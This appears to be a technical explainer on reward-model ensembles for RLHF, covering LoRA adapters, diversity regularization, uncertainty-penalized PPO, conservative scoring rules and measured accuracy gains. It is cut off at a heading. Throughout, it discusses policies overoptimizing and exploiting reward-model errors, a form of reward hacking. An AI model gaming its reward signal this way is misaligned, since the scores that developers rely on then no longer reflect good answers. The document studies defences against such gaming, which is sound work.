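The OPT experiment also does not show how well the method works at larger scale or on other kinds of prompt. Its policy, reward models and gold model all came from one model family, so the experiment could miss errors they share. Ahmed and colleagues planned to test larger models and preference data from more natural sources next.

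## LoRA ensembles: a small adapter for each member

Each member of a LoRA ensemble has its own linear head and an adapter that lets it compute its own features from an answer. The adapters come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced as an efficient way to fine-tune one large model for many tasks.

### How LoRA works

A Transformer does most of its work by multiplying vectors by weight matrices. A matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns turns a vector z of length d_in into one of length d_out. Full fine-tuning changes every entry of W. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, which add a correction to the output:

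output = Wz + (α/r) · BAz

A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. Developers keep r, the rank, far below d_in and d_out. A condenses z into r numbers, B turns those numbers into a correction of length d_out, and the constant α scales the correction. The adapter of a fine-tuned version consists of all the A and B matrices that version adds to the model.

A rank-r adapter trains r(d_in + d_out) weights per matrix instead of d_in · d_out. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as typical values. For a square matrix, that means about 66,000 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million. LoRA relies on the hypothesis that fine-tuning mostly changes a matrix in a few directions. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough in GPT-3, whose matrices are up to 12,288 wide.

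Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so every member's backbone initially behaves exactly like the original. The members come apart because each has a different A. Write G for the gradient that full fine-tuning would use to update W. Leaving out the constant α/r, the first gradient step of size s changes the member's effective weights by

−s · G · AᵀA

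Multiplying by AᵀA removes the part of the gradient outside the span of A's rows, so each member begins by learning from a different random part of the same gradient.

### What adapters add to separate heads

With its own adapter, member i scores an answer as

r_i(x,y) = η_i · φ_i(x,y)

whereas the heads of a linear-layer ensemble all read the same φ(x,y). Suppose a direction v in some layer records whether a summary contradicts its source, and the frozen matrix W maps v to zero. Unless the information reaches the output by another route, two summaries that differ only in this respect get the same features, and every head scores them equally. An adapter with v as a row of A can pass the information on. A member whose rows are perpendicular to v would still miss it, so the two members could disagree about a contradiction that no set of heads could detect.

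Each member of a LoRA ensemble computes its own feature vector for an answer, so the ensemble's average can't be reduced to a single reward model of the same form, whereas an average of linear heads can. The drawback is that scoring an answer takes a separate pass through the backbone for each member.

Image classification results give a rough idea of how much each part of the design contributes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, *LoRA-Ensemble* reports 73.4% accuracy for 16 heads on a frozen backbone, 79.6% for a single model with LoRA, and 82.5% for 16 LoRA members. Adapting the backbone therefore accounts for about two thirds of the 9.1-point difference between the two ensembles, and combining several adapted versions accounts for the rest.

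### Training the backbone before the adapters

Zhang and colleagues found that training only the adapters produced poor reward models. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions but not to predict rewards, and concluded that the whole backbone needed training first. They train in two stages, using two datasets from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating RLHF.

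1. Train the backbone and three heads as a linear-layer ensemble on a set of noisy, simulated preferences.
2. Freeze the backbone and give each member a randomly initialized adapter. Then train each member's adapter and head on a set of human preferences.

The first stage determines much of what the members have in common. If training on the simulated preferences makes the backbone overrate long answers, all three members start with that bias, and only the second stage can correct it. Since all members are trained on the same human comparisons, their differences come from the random starting values of their adapters and any remaining differences between their heads.

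Later results support training the backbone on preferences first, but don't suggest that this is always necessary. *RewardUQ* found that LoRA ensembles also predicted preferences more accurately when their backbone was already a reward model. They depended on this less than frozen-backbone heads did, because adapters can partly make up for unsuitable features.

### Making the adapters independent

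Zhai, Zhang and colleagues report in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) that ordinary LoRA ensembles give unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates. They suspect the members are too alike because each learns only a small update to the same frozen weights.

Zhai and colleagues' evidence for this is indirect. They ran PPO against an ordinary LoRA ensemble and tracked the members' disagreement as the policy moved away from its starting point. Disagreement rose steeply up to a KL divergence of about 50. After that, it no longer distinguished good answers well from those of an overoptimized policy, whose divergence was roughly 50 to 100. When they trained the ensemble with an extra term that rewards diversity, disagreement rose gradually over the whole range.

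To compute the diversity term, Zhai and colleagues stack the A matrices of all k members vertically into a matrix with kr rows. Its rank is r if the members are identical and kr if all the rows are linearly independent. Rank is a whole number, so gradient descent cannot increase it smoothly, and they therefore use the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. These values measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different perpendicular directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Dividing by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, prevents training from raising the term just by making the weights larger.

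The table shows the result for two members of rank 1, each with a single row of length 1.

| Rows of the two members | Angle | Rank | Singular values | Nuclear norm ÷ Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0° | 1 | 1.41 and 0 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) and (1.00, 0.02) | 1° | 2 | 1.41 and 0.01 | 1.01 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 45° | 2 | 1.31 and 0.54 | 1.31 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 90° | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |

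Turning one row by a single degree raises the rank to its maximum, although the members are still almost identical. The ratio in the last column equals √(1 + sin θ) for an angle θ between 0° and 90°, so it rises until the rows are perpendicular.

With r̄ for the average of the members' scores, the full training loss is

loss = −log σ(r̄(x,y_w) − r̄(x,y_l)) − λ · (average of the ratio over the adapted matrices)

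where λ sets the weight of the diversity term. (The paper prints both terms with a positive sign, which makes the expression something to maximize, although it calls it a loss.)

The preference part of this loss depends only on the average score. If one member scores the preferred answer 3 points above the rejected one and another scores it 1 point below, the loss is the same as if both scored it 1 point above. The members of Zhai and colleagues' ensemble can therefore disagree even on the training data, which could make disagreement a less specific sign that an answer is unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues' method instead trains each member to fit the labels by itself.

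### What the diversity term can achieve

Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* that, for adapters of equal size, the nuclear norm is largest when each member's rows are perpendicular to every other member's. This is possible as long as the total number of rows, kr, is no larger than the input width, d_in. Five members of rank 16 have only 80 rows, which easily fit into a width of 4,096. The maximum also requires the rows within each adapter to be perpendicular and equally long. The nuclear norm can therefore rise because each adapter spreads out its own rows, even if the members become no more different from each other.

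Independent random rows with 4,096 entries are almost perpendicular, typically with a cosine of about 1/64. For five members of rank 8, the ratio therefore starts only about 0.1% below its maximum. If the members are initialized independently, the diversity term mainly keeps them from aligning during training.

Riaz and colleagues report this alignment. They trained five rank-16 adapters on Qwen3-8B as policies that search for solutions to mathematical problems, and used the adapters' disagreement to encourage exploration. On a circle-packing problem, disagreement was about 3,300 times lower without the nuclear-norm term. In pilot runs, the adapters' rows became nearly parallel within two or three epochs.

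But each epoch was a single gradient step, and at a learning rate of 0.00004, two or three steps could hardly have made independent random rows parallel. The paper mentions a "shared LoRA initialisation", so the adapters probably started almost identical. If so, the result is good evidence that the term can separate similar adapters, but not that independently initialised adapters become similar.

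Perpendicular rows also don't guarantee different scores. If two input directions usually carry the same information in real text, two members that each use a different one can still agree. The scores depend on the matrix B as well, which determines how a member uses the information that A extracts.

### Averaging inside the layers or at the output

One equation in Zhai and colleagues' paper averages the adapters within each layer:

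output = (1/k) · Σ (Wz + B_i A_i z)

Taken literally, this would merge all members into a single model at every layer. All members would share one feature vector per answer, so their scores could differ only through their heads, as in a linear-layer ensemble.

The paper's loss and its formula for uncertainty, however, both use a separate score from each member. The diversity term also changed how disagreement developed during PPO, which would be hard to explain if the adapters had been merged before producing a score. Most plausibly, each member runs the whole backbone with its own adapter, and only the outputs are averaged. *LoRA-Ensemble* explicitly works this way. Averaging the outputs generally gives a different result from averaging the adapters, because a Transformer's layers are non-linear.

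### PPO with an uncertainty penalty

Zhai and colleagues measure uncertainty, u, by the standard deviation of the members' scores for an answer. The reward for PPO is

r̄(x,y) − β₂ · (u(x,y) − ū)

where β₂ is the strength of the penalty and ū is the average uncertainty of all answers seen so far. An answer with average uncertainty keeps its full score, while one on which the members agree unusually well gets a bonus.

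Suppose β₂ is 0.5 and ū is 1. An answer with an average score of 3 and an uncertainty of 2 then receives a reward of 2.5, while one with a score of 2.8 and an uncertainty of 0.5 receives 3.05, so the penalty reverses their order. Without subtracting ū, the rewards would be 2 and 2.55. The difference between them is the same, so centring doesn't change which answer the policy should prefer at a given moment. It keeps the overall level of the reward steady when typical disagreement changes.

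Zhai and colleagues add a penalty for disagreement between ensemble members because the usual KL penalty can be weak for bad answers. The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_init(y|x). If the policy writes an answer half as often as the starting model did, the logarithm is −0.69 and the KL penalty becomes a small bonus, even if the answer is poor and the reward model greatly overrates it. The disagreement penalty can still lower that answer's reward.

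They also keep a KL term but remove it from the PPO reward. Instead, they minimize the squared logarithm directly, with a separate weight β₁, so that the two penalties interfere less.

### Results on summaries and dialogue

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, with five members in each ensemble. The first was TL;DR, in which the policy summarizes Reddit posts. The policy was an OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the reward models used an OPT backbone with about 350 million. The gold reward model was GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to judge summaries. It also relabeled the training comparisons, so its scores defined the correct preferences.

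For the second task, the policy wrote the assistant's next turn in conversations from Anthropic's Helpful dataset, which has human preference labels. The policy and the reward models used Llama2-7B. The gold model, SteamSHP-XL, had only 3 billion parameters, but Zhai and colleagues chose it because it was trained on more data. The reward models were trained on the original human labels, which could conflict with the gold model's scores.

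The table gives the reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons and their expected calibration error, for which lower is better.

| Backbone | Training method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | One model, full fine-tuning | 69.4% | 0.485 |
| OPT | LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.480 |
| OPT | LoRA ensemble with diversity term | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Llama2-7B | One model, full fine-tuning | 68.5% | 0.515 |
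| Llama2-7B | LoRA ensemble | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| Llama2-7B | LoRA ensemble with diversity term | 72.0% | 0.485 |

The diversity term made practically no difference with OPT and added one percentage point of accuracy with Llama. The adapters also worked without the first stage that Zhang and colleagues considered necessary. Although the backbones were trained only on demonstrations, the LoRA ensembles were at least as accurate as a fully fine-tuned reward model. Differences in adapter size, data or learning rate might explain why the two teams' findings were so different.

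The calibration errors are harder to interpret. The usual method groups predictions by their predicted probability and checks how often those in each group are right. Zhai and colleagues instead group comparisons by the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. A prediction is correct exactly when this difference is positive, so the accuracy within almost every group is either 100% or 0%. Under this definition, a well-calibrated model whose probabilities are all close to 50% would have an error of about 0.5. The figures in the table are all near that value, so they are weak evidence about calibration. With the usual definition, *RewardUQ* found errors below 0.1 for LoRA ensembles and three other methods on two sizes of Qwen 3.

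The PPO experiments provide better evidence for the uncertainty penalty. The summarization policy still overoptimized when it trained on the diverse ensemble's average score alone. With the penalty, the members' disagreement stayed within a limited range and the gold score no longer collapsed, across four random seeds. The penalty lowered the policy's score from the reward ensemble but raised its score from the gold model. Zhai and colleagues point out that the penalty may also keep the policy from exploring good but unfamiliar answers.

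They also compared the whole method with standard RLHF, which used one fully fine-tuned reward model. Their method reached higher gold scores on both tasks, with a smaller KL divergence on summaries. They call the margin large but show it only in curves, without giving numbers. The comparison changes the reward model, the uncertainty penalty and the treatment of the KL term at once. The experiment without the penalty isolates the penalty's effect, but no experiment combines the penalty with an ordinary LoRA ensemble, so they did not test whether the diversity term leads to a better policy.

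### Are LoRA members really too alike?

Measurements from image classification contradict Zhai and colleagues' suspicion. *LoRA-Ensemble* compared 16 LoRA members with 16 fully fine-tuned models on photographs of skin lesions. Both groups started from the same pretrained network, but the LoRA members disagreed with each other more often. The strongest new directions in their weights were almost perpendicular between members, although training included no diversity term. The fully fine-tuned models stayed close to the pretrained weights and therefore to each other.

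Combining the members raised accuracy from 83.2% to 88.0% with LoRA, but only from 84.1% to 85.8% with full fine-tuning. Less correlated errors among the LoRA members would explain the larger gain. One possible reason for the conflict with Zhai and colleagues is that *LoRA-Ensemble* describes random starting values for both A and B. Its members would then differ before training begins, whereas members whose B starts at zero start with the same backbone features.

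Other studies found less diversity among LoRA members. In *ST-LoRA* (2026), which divides agricultural images into regions, LoRA members were less diverse than fully trained ones on every measure until the team added random changes to the training images. *ST-LoRA* takes all its members from a single training run, which probably makes them more alike. *LoMETab* (2026) trained models for tabular data from scratch and found that members of the form W + AB soon stopped becoming more different from one another. Members stayed more diverse when the low-rank product AB instead rescaled the entries of W.

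Developers can also try to increase diversity by changing the rank or the training data. In *POETS* (2026), which trains ensembles of language-model policies, raising the rank from 16 to 256 made the members more diverse, and so did randomly reweighting the training examples separately for each member. But *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), which predicts brain activity, found that changing the seed, rank or training subset added little diversity compared with changing the model architecture. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also varied the rank, but notes that its comparison also changes how training proceeds, so rank alone may not explain the differences in spread.

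*RewardUQ* tested eight rank-16 adapters for reward models, with the same regularisation towards initial values that it used for heads. The strongest of the three regularisation settings was not the best on any of six backbones.

More diversity can also make each member less accurate. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, a training penalty made the spread between paired language models 2.3 to 2.7 times as large, but each member's predictions became worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit from the added spread. Models trained independently from different seeds still had more spread and made better combined predictions. In contrast, the accuracy of Zhai and colleagues' Llama ensemble rose with the diversity term, but this is a single result with a gain of one percentage point.

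## Combining the members' scores for Best-of-n and PPO

An ensemble of k members gives each answer k scores, but Best-of-n and PPO need a single number. The simplest rule is to average the scores. Other rules, known as conservative scoring, lower the result when the members disagree, because disagreement suggests that the answer is unfamiliar and its score may be too high.

### Five rules and an example

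Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same prompt. Answer A gets 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2, which are close together. Answer B gets 4.0, 1.0 and 1.6, with one score far above the other two.

Write r̄ for the mean of an answer's scores and s² for their variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

s² = (1/k) · Σ (r_i − r̄)²

For A, the mean is 2.0 and the variance is (0 + 0.04 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.027. For B, the mean is 2.2 and the variance is (3.24 + 1.44 + 0.36)/3 = 1.68. The standard deviations s are about 0.16 and 1.30.

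| Rule | Formula | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | r̄ | 2.00 | 2.20 | B |
| Median | middle score | 2.00 | 1.60 | A |
| Minimum | lowest r_i | 1.80 | 1.00 | A |
| Lower confidence bound, β = 1 | r̄ − β·s | 1.84 | 0.90 | A |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | r̄ − λ·s² | 1.99 | 1.36 | A |

Coste and colleagues compared the mean with the minimum (which they call worst-case optimization) and the variance penalty (uncertainty-weighted optimization). Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues subtracted an adjustable multiple of the standard deviation from the mean and called the result the lower confidence bound. Their coefficient β is unrelated to the KL penalty's weight, which is also written β.

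B has the higher mean only because the first member scored it 4.0. If that score had been below 3.4, A would have had the higher mean. Averaging reduces one member's overestimate to a third, but the policy can still exploit what remains.

The size of a single extreme score doesn't affect the median. If the first member had given B a score of 40, B's median would still be 1.6. This protects against one faulty member, but it doesn't make the median conservative, because a single very low score can be a valid warning and its size has no effect either. For example, the median of 4.0, 3.8 and −5.0 is 3.8.

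The minimum score is too high only if every member's score is too high. Coste and colleagues consider it an advantage that this rule has no coefficient to tune, but the size of the ensemble has a similar effect. If the members' scores are independent and normally distributed around a common value, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below that value, the lowest of five 1.16 and the lowest of ten 1.54. Adding members therefore lowers the minimum more for answers whose scores vary widely between members.

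The last two rules let developers choose how heavily to penalize disagreement. In the example, B keeps its lead if β is below about 0.18 or λ is below about 0.12.

### Side effects of penalizing spread

The term "lower confidence bound" suggests a statistical guarantee that a handful of reward models can't provide. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a ByteDance system for choosing what online shoppers see, trains on the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation but treats this as a heuristic. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives a bound with better statistical support from the large-sample distribution of the reward model's estimated parameters. Its version of Best-of-n returns the answer with the highest bound.

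Penalizing spread can also lower an answer's combined score when one member's score rises. If three members all give an answer 2, every rule returns 2. If one of them gives it 8 instead, the mean rises to 4, but the lower confidence bound falls to 1.17 and the variance-penalized score to 0. An answer can therefore lose to a rival even when no member scores the rival higher. This can't happen with the mean, the median or the minimum, which never fall when a member's score rises.

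If all members start from the same score, the lower confidence bound has the problem when β exceeds 1/√(k−1). This threshold is about 0.71 for three members and 0.5 for five, so the natural-looking choice of β = 1 is above it in both cases.

The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. If all scores in the example were ten times smaller, the lower confidence bound would shrink tenfold and still rank A above B. But the variance would shrink a hundredfold. With λ still at 0.5, A would get 0.200 and B 0.212, so the variance penalty would rank B above A. Developers who switch to a reward model with a different range of scores therefore have to adjust λ.

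The definition of variance matters in small ensembles. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of squared distances by k, as in the example, while Hahami and colleagues divide it by k − 1. Dividing by k − 1 makes the variance 50% larger for three members and 25% larger for five, so the same λ gives a stronger penalty.

### Giving the members a common zero

Every rule except the mean requires the members' scores to be comparable, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this. The preference loss depends only on score differences, so adding any constant C(x) to all of a member's scores for prompt x leaves its loss unchanged. This constant can differ across prompts and members.

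In the example, suppose the first member's scores for this prompt were 4 points lower, so that A got −2.0 and B got 0.0. The member would still predict an 88% chance that a labeler prefers B. The minimum would be −2.0 for A and 0.0 for B, the variance penalty would give −1.12 and 0.65, and the lower confidence bound would give −1.23 and 0.21. All three rules would switch from A to B, although no member's prediction would have changed.

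The switch happens because the offset brings the first member's suspicious score for B close to the other two members' scores and makes its unremarkable score for A look like an outlier. The median still ranks A higher in this case, but its order would switch if the second member's scores were 3 points higher instead. The mean always keeps the same order, because a constant offset moves both averages by the same amount.

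To remove this freedom, Eisenstein and colleagues add a centering term to the training loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) + η · (r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))²

They set η to 0.01. The first term depends only on the difference between the two scores and the second only on their sum. If a member gives two answers 2.0 and 4.0, the second term adds 0.01 × 36 = 0.36 to the loss. Scores of −1.0 and 1.0 express the same preference and add nothing, so training moves the member toward them. (The paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, which would push the scores away from zero. It works as intended when added to a loss.)

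TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training, includes this term as an option. Its documentation page *Reward Modeling* recommends the same value of 0.01, but the option is off by default. Developers who train several reward models with the default settings and then take the minimum score may therefore be comparing scores with different zero points.

The centering term acts only on training prompts, so the members' offsets will be similar on a new prompt only if the centering generalizes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) also considers rescaling each member by its mean and standard deviation on separate calibration data, but notes that this global correction doesn't necessarily remove offsets that vary between prompts.

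Another solution is to center the scores separately for each prompt after training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does this for an ensemble of policies trained directly on preferences, whose probabilities imply a reward for each answer. The method averages each member's rewards over answers to the same prompt that were not in the training data, subtracts that average from the member's rewards, and then takes the minimum across members.

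With Best-of-n, developers could instead subtract each member's average score over the n candidates, which removes C(x) exactly and needs no extra data. This requires more than two candidates. With only A and B, each member's adjusted scores average zero, so B's scores are A's with the signs reversed. Both answers then have the same variance across members, and a penalty on spread cannot distinguish them. The worked example therefore assumes that each member's zero point comes from other answers to the prompt.

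Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a summary is factually correct, don't have this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues note that such labels determine the level of a score as well as the differences between scores.

### One formula behind three of the rules

Hahami and colleagues showed in June 2026 that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty can all come from one formula. They treat an answer's reward as uncertain. In an ensemble of k members, each member's score is one possible value, with probability 1/k. They then imagine an adversary who changes these probabilities to minimize the expected reward plus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the new probabilities q_i and the original ones.

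The adversary therefore chooses weights that minimize

Σ q_i·r_i + β · Σ q_i·log(k·q_i)

where the weights must add up to 1. The solution takes three steps.

1. At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one member to another must not change the total. This requires r_i + β·log(k·q_i) to be the same for every member.
2. The weights must then be proportional to exp(−r_i/β), so lower scores get more weight.
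3. Since the weights add up to 1, the common value in the first step is −β·log[(1/k)·Σ exp(−r_i/β)]. The quantity being minimized is the average of that common value over the members, so it has the same value.

In general form, with E for the average over the possible rewards, the effective reward is

−β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

With β = 1, the adversary puts 3% of the weight on B's score of 4.0, 63% on its 1.0 and 34% on its 1.6. The effective reward, including the adversary's penalty, is about 1.63 for B and about 1.99 for A, so the formula ranks A higher.

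When β is very large, the penalty for changing the weights keeps them equal, and the formula gives the mean. When β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. For any β, the result lies between the minimum and the mean, and is at most β·log k above the minimum. It also rises whenever any member's score rises, whereas penalizing spread can lower the result when one score rises.

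To get the variance penalty, suppose the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². The average of exp(−r/β) is then exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions it is only an approximation that gets worse as β shrinks. The table compares it with the exact formula for the two answers.

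| β | A, exact | A, variance penalty | B, exact | B, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.63 | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.87 | 1.11 | −6.20 |

At β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives B a reward far below its lowest score of 1.0. Hahami and colleagues note that no reweighting of the members could produce a reward that low. The low reward can still make sense if the members are a small sample from a wide range of plausible reward models, some of which would score B much lower.

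Economists call the formula the entropic risk measure. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it gives the guaranteed amount that a person with a particular aversion to risk would value as much as a gamble. Such a person would accept a guaranteed 1.63 instead of a random draw from B's three scores, even though the draw averages 2.2.

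### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to RLHF's β, the weight of the KL penalty, so that λ no longer needs tuning. But typical KL weights are small. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of preference-training methods, uses 0.05 in most PPO runs. With that weight, λ would be 10, whereas Coste and colleagues got their best Best-of-n results with λ = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 1.

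With β = 0.05, the exact formula gives B a reward of 1.05, barely above the minimum, while the variance penalty gives −14.6. So the two versions differ most at the KL weights developers use in practice. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two β's have different roles and need not be equal, but if developers choose them separately, λ becomes a free parameter again.

The derivation also assumes an adversary. The same paper shows that averaging over the uncertainty instead gives the opposite result. For each member, the best policy gives an answer a probability proportional to π_init(y|x)·exp(r_i/β). Averaging these weights over the members corresponds to an effective reward of β·log E[exp(r/β)], which rises with disagreement. With β = 1, B would get 3.03 and A 2.01. The reason to lower an uncertain answer's score is therefore the evidence that optimization favors answers whose scores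 are too high, not the uncertainty alone.

Noise in the variance estimate also limits how well the penalty works. With five members, the estimate is typically off by about 71%. If the scores are normally distributed, it is less than a quarter of the true variance about 9% of the time. Among 100 Best-of-n candidates, about nine therefore get a penalty that is far too small, and the selection favors them.

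Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because the exact formula also depends on finer features of the distribution, which are even harder to estimate from a few members than the variance is. When applied directly to a few scores, the exact formula overestimates the reward on average, and a single low score can determine the result when β is small.

The theory doesn't establish which rule leads to better answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the lower confidence bound and the mean performed about equally well. None of the rules that Afrin and Shihab tested on school mathematics problems clearly beat the mean.

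### Where the score enters Best-of-n

In Best-of-n, each ensemble member scores each candidate once, so three members and 100 candidates produce 300 scores. The combination rule reduces these to one score per candidate, and the user gets the candidate with the highest combined score.

Combining the members' scores before choosing an answer can give a different result from letting each member choose and then taking a vote. In the example, A would win a vote two to one, because the second and third members score it higher. But B has the higher mean score, because the first member scores B 2 points above A, while the other two score A above B by only 0.8 and 0.6 points.

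Best-of-n uses only the order of the combined scores, so the size of the winner's lead doesn't matter. A penalty that lowers every candidate's score equally has no effect. If the members' scores are equally spread for every candidate, both penalties on spread therefore lead to the same choice as the mean.

### Where the score enters PPO

During PPO, the ensemble scores the answers the policy generates as it changes. The combined score replaces the single reward model's score. The algorithm then subtracts the KL penalty from the combined score and uses the result to update the policy. If the KL penalty for answer B is 0.15, B's variance-penalized score of 1.36 becomes a final reward of 1.21.

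PPO treats each token of an answer as a separate action, so the reward has to be divided among the tokens. In the usual arrangement, described in *Back to Basics* (2024), the final token receives the reward model's score, and every token receives its own share of the KL penalty. The ensemble therefore needs to score only complete answers, and it scores each one only once, even if PPO uses the answer for several updates. Coste and colleagues, for example, collected 256 answers at a time and made four training passes over them.

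The PPO update needs only the value of the combined score, not its gradient with respect to the text. Rules such as the minimum and the median therefore cause no technical difficulty, even though they switch abruptly from one member to another.

Some versions of PPO also rescale the reward. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) normalizes rewards with their past mean and variance and clips extreme values before applying the KL penalty, whereas *Unpacking DPO and PPO* does not normalize rewards. Normalizing the combined score does not give the members a common zero, because the combination rule has already compared their scores. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation also changes their size relative to the KL penalty, so the same penalty coefficient β can limit the policy more or less strictly.

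Unlike Best-of-n, PPO depends on the size of the differences between combined scores. In the example, the variance penalty lowers B's score by 0.84 points. With β = 0.05, this divides B's weight in the optimal policy by e^16.8, or about 20 million. PPO's small updates may stop well short of that optimum, but a penalty barely large enough to change the winner in Best-of-n can have a much stronger effect during PPO training.

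## Whether ensembles predict preferences more accurately

An ensemble can improve on a single reward model in three ways. It can pick the preferred answer more often, it can give more realistic probabilities, and disagreement between its members can signal errors. Improving one doesn't guarantee improving the others, so each needs its own measure.

Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the labeler's choice the higher score. Calibration is how closely the model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right, and is usually measured by the expected calibration error. To compute this error, researchers group comparisons by predicted probability, find the gap in each group between the average prediction and the share predicted correctly, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

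Suppose a reward model judges 100 comparisons. In 60 of them it gives its favored answer a 60% chance, and it is right in 33 (55%). In the other 40 it gives a 90% chance and is right in 32 (80%). Its accuracy is 65%, and its calibration error is

0.6 × |0.55 − 0.60| + 0.4 × |0.80 − 0.90| = 0.07

A model that favored the same answers but always gave them a 65% chance would have zero calibration error, although its probabilities would never show which comparisons were doubtful. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds that good calibration and high accuracy tend to go together in real reward models, though not always.

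A common measure of the warning signal is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the ensemble's members disagree more on a randomly chosen comparison that the ensemble got wrong than on a randomly chosen one that it got right. A signal no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

### How much averaging adds to accuracy

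Averaging five separately trained reward models adds about one or two percentage points to accuracy. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on public preference data and tested several combination rules on RewardBench. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Category | One model | Mean of five | Variance penalty | Minimum |
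|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 96.1 | 95.5 | 94.6 |
| Chat-Hard | 48.8 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 47.8 |
| Safety | 75.3 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 73.9 |
| Reasoning | 94.0 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 94.2 |
| Overall | 82.9 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 82.4 |

Using the ensemble's mean removed about one error in nine. It hardly helped on Chat-Hard, where the worse answer often looks attractive and the single model did no better than chance. The models apparently made the same mistakes there.

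Using the lowest score from the ensemble's members was slightly less accurate than using a single model. The members' scores didn't share a zero point, so the lowest scores for two answers may not be comparable. Conservative scoring like this is meant for the unusual answers that optimization produces, so a small loss of accuracy on ordinary comparisons doesn't rule it out.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, found a smaller gain. They fine-tuned five copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to predict which of two answers a much larger language model would prefer. Each copy trained on about 10,000 comparisons, and no two copies shared any prompts. On 37,614 held-out comparisons, the individual copies were right 74.1% to 75.2% of the time, and the ensemble average was right 75.7%.

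Such a small gain implies that the members made mostly the same errors. Suppose the true difference in quality between two answers and the error in the predicted difference are independent and normally distributed, with variances τ² and σ². A model then ranks the answers correctly with probability

1/2 + arctan(τ/σ)/π

Under this assumption, a rise in accuracy from 74.7% to 75.7% with five members corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85 between their errors. Uncorrelated errors would have raised accuracy to about 86%. Separate training prompts therefore did little to make the members independent, perhaps because all five started from the same language model. This calculation also counts mistakes in the labels as shared errors.

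Formenti and colleagues did not train a single model on all five parts of the data, which would have been a natural comparison. For summarization, Stiennon and colleagues measured a gain of 1.1 points each time the data doubled. At that rate, five times as much data would add about 2.5 points, more than the ensemble did.

The evidence is mixed on whether ensembles help more when their members are built on different language models. *BaseReward* (2025) averaged two reward models that can also judge answers about images, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Across three benchmarks with images, the two members averaged 81.0 and 78.1, and the ensemble averaged 82.6. On RewardBench, which has only text, the members scored 80.9 and 86.0, and the ensemble scored 85.8, just below the better member. Weighting the members by their validation accuracy did worse than a plain average in both cases.

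Adding a third member, trained only on text, raised the RewardBench score to 88.3. Some of that rise may come from the new member's own strength, since *BaseReward* also found that text-only language models judge text better than models that handle images.

A larger reward model can also add a point or two. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports average scores of 70.9, 77.8 and 79.3 on a set of benchmarks for reward models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Doubling the size from 4 to 8 billion added 1.5 points, close to what Sun and colleagues gained from five models, though the comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ.

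Much larger gains are possible when errors are random. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), a language model prompted to grade answers was right 71.7% of the time with one score per answer, 77.3% with the average of two and 81.5% with the average of eight. A prompted judge can give the same answer a different score each time, and averaging removes much of this noise. A trained reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so it doesn't have this noise to remove.

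### Whether averaging improves calibration

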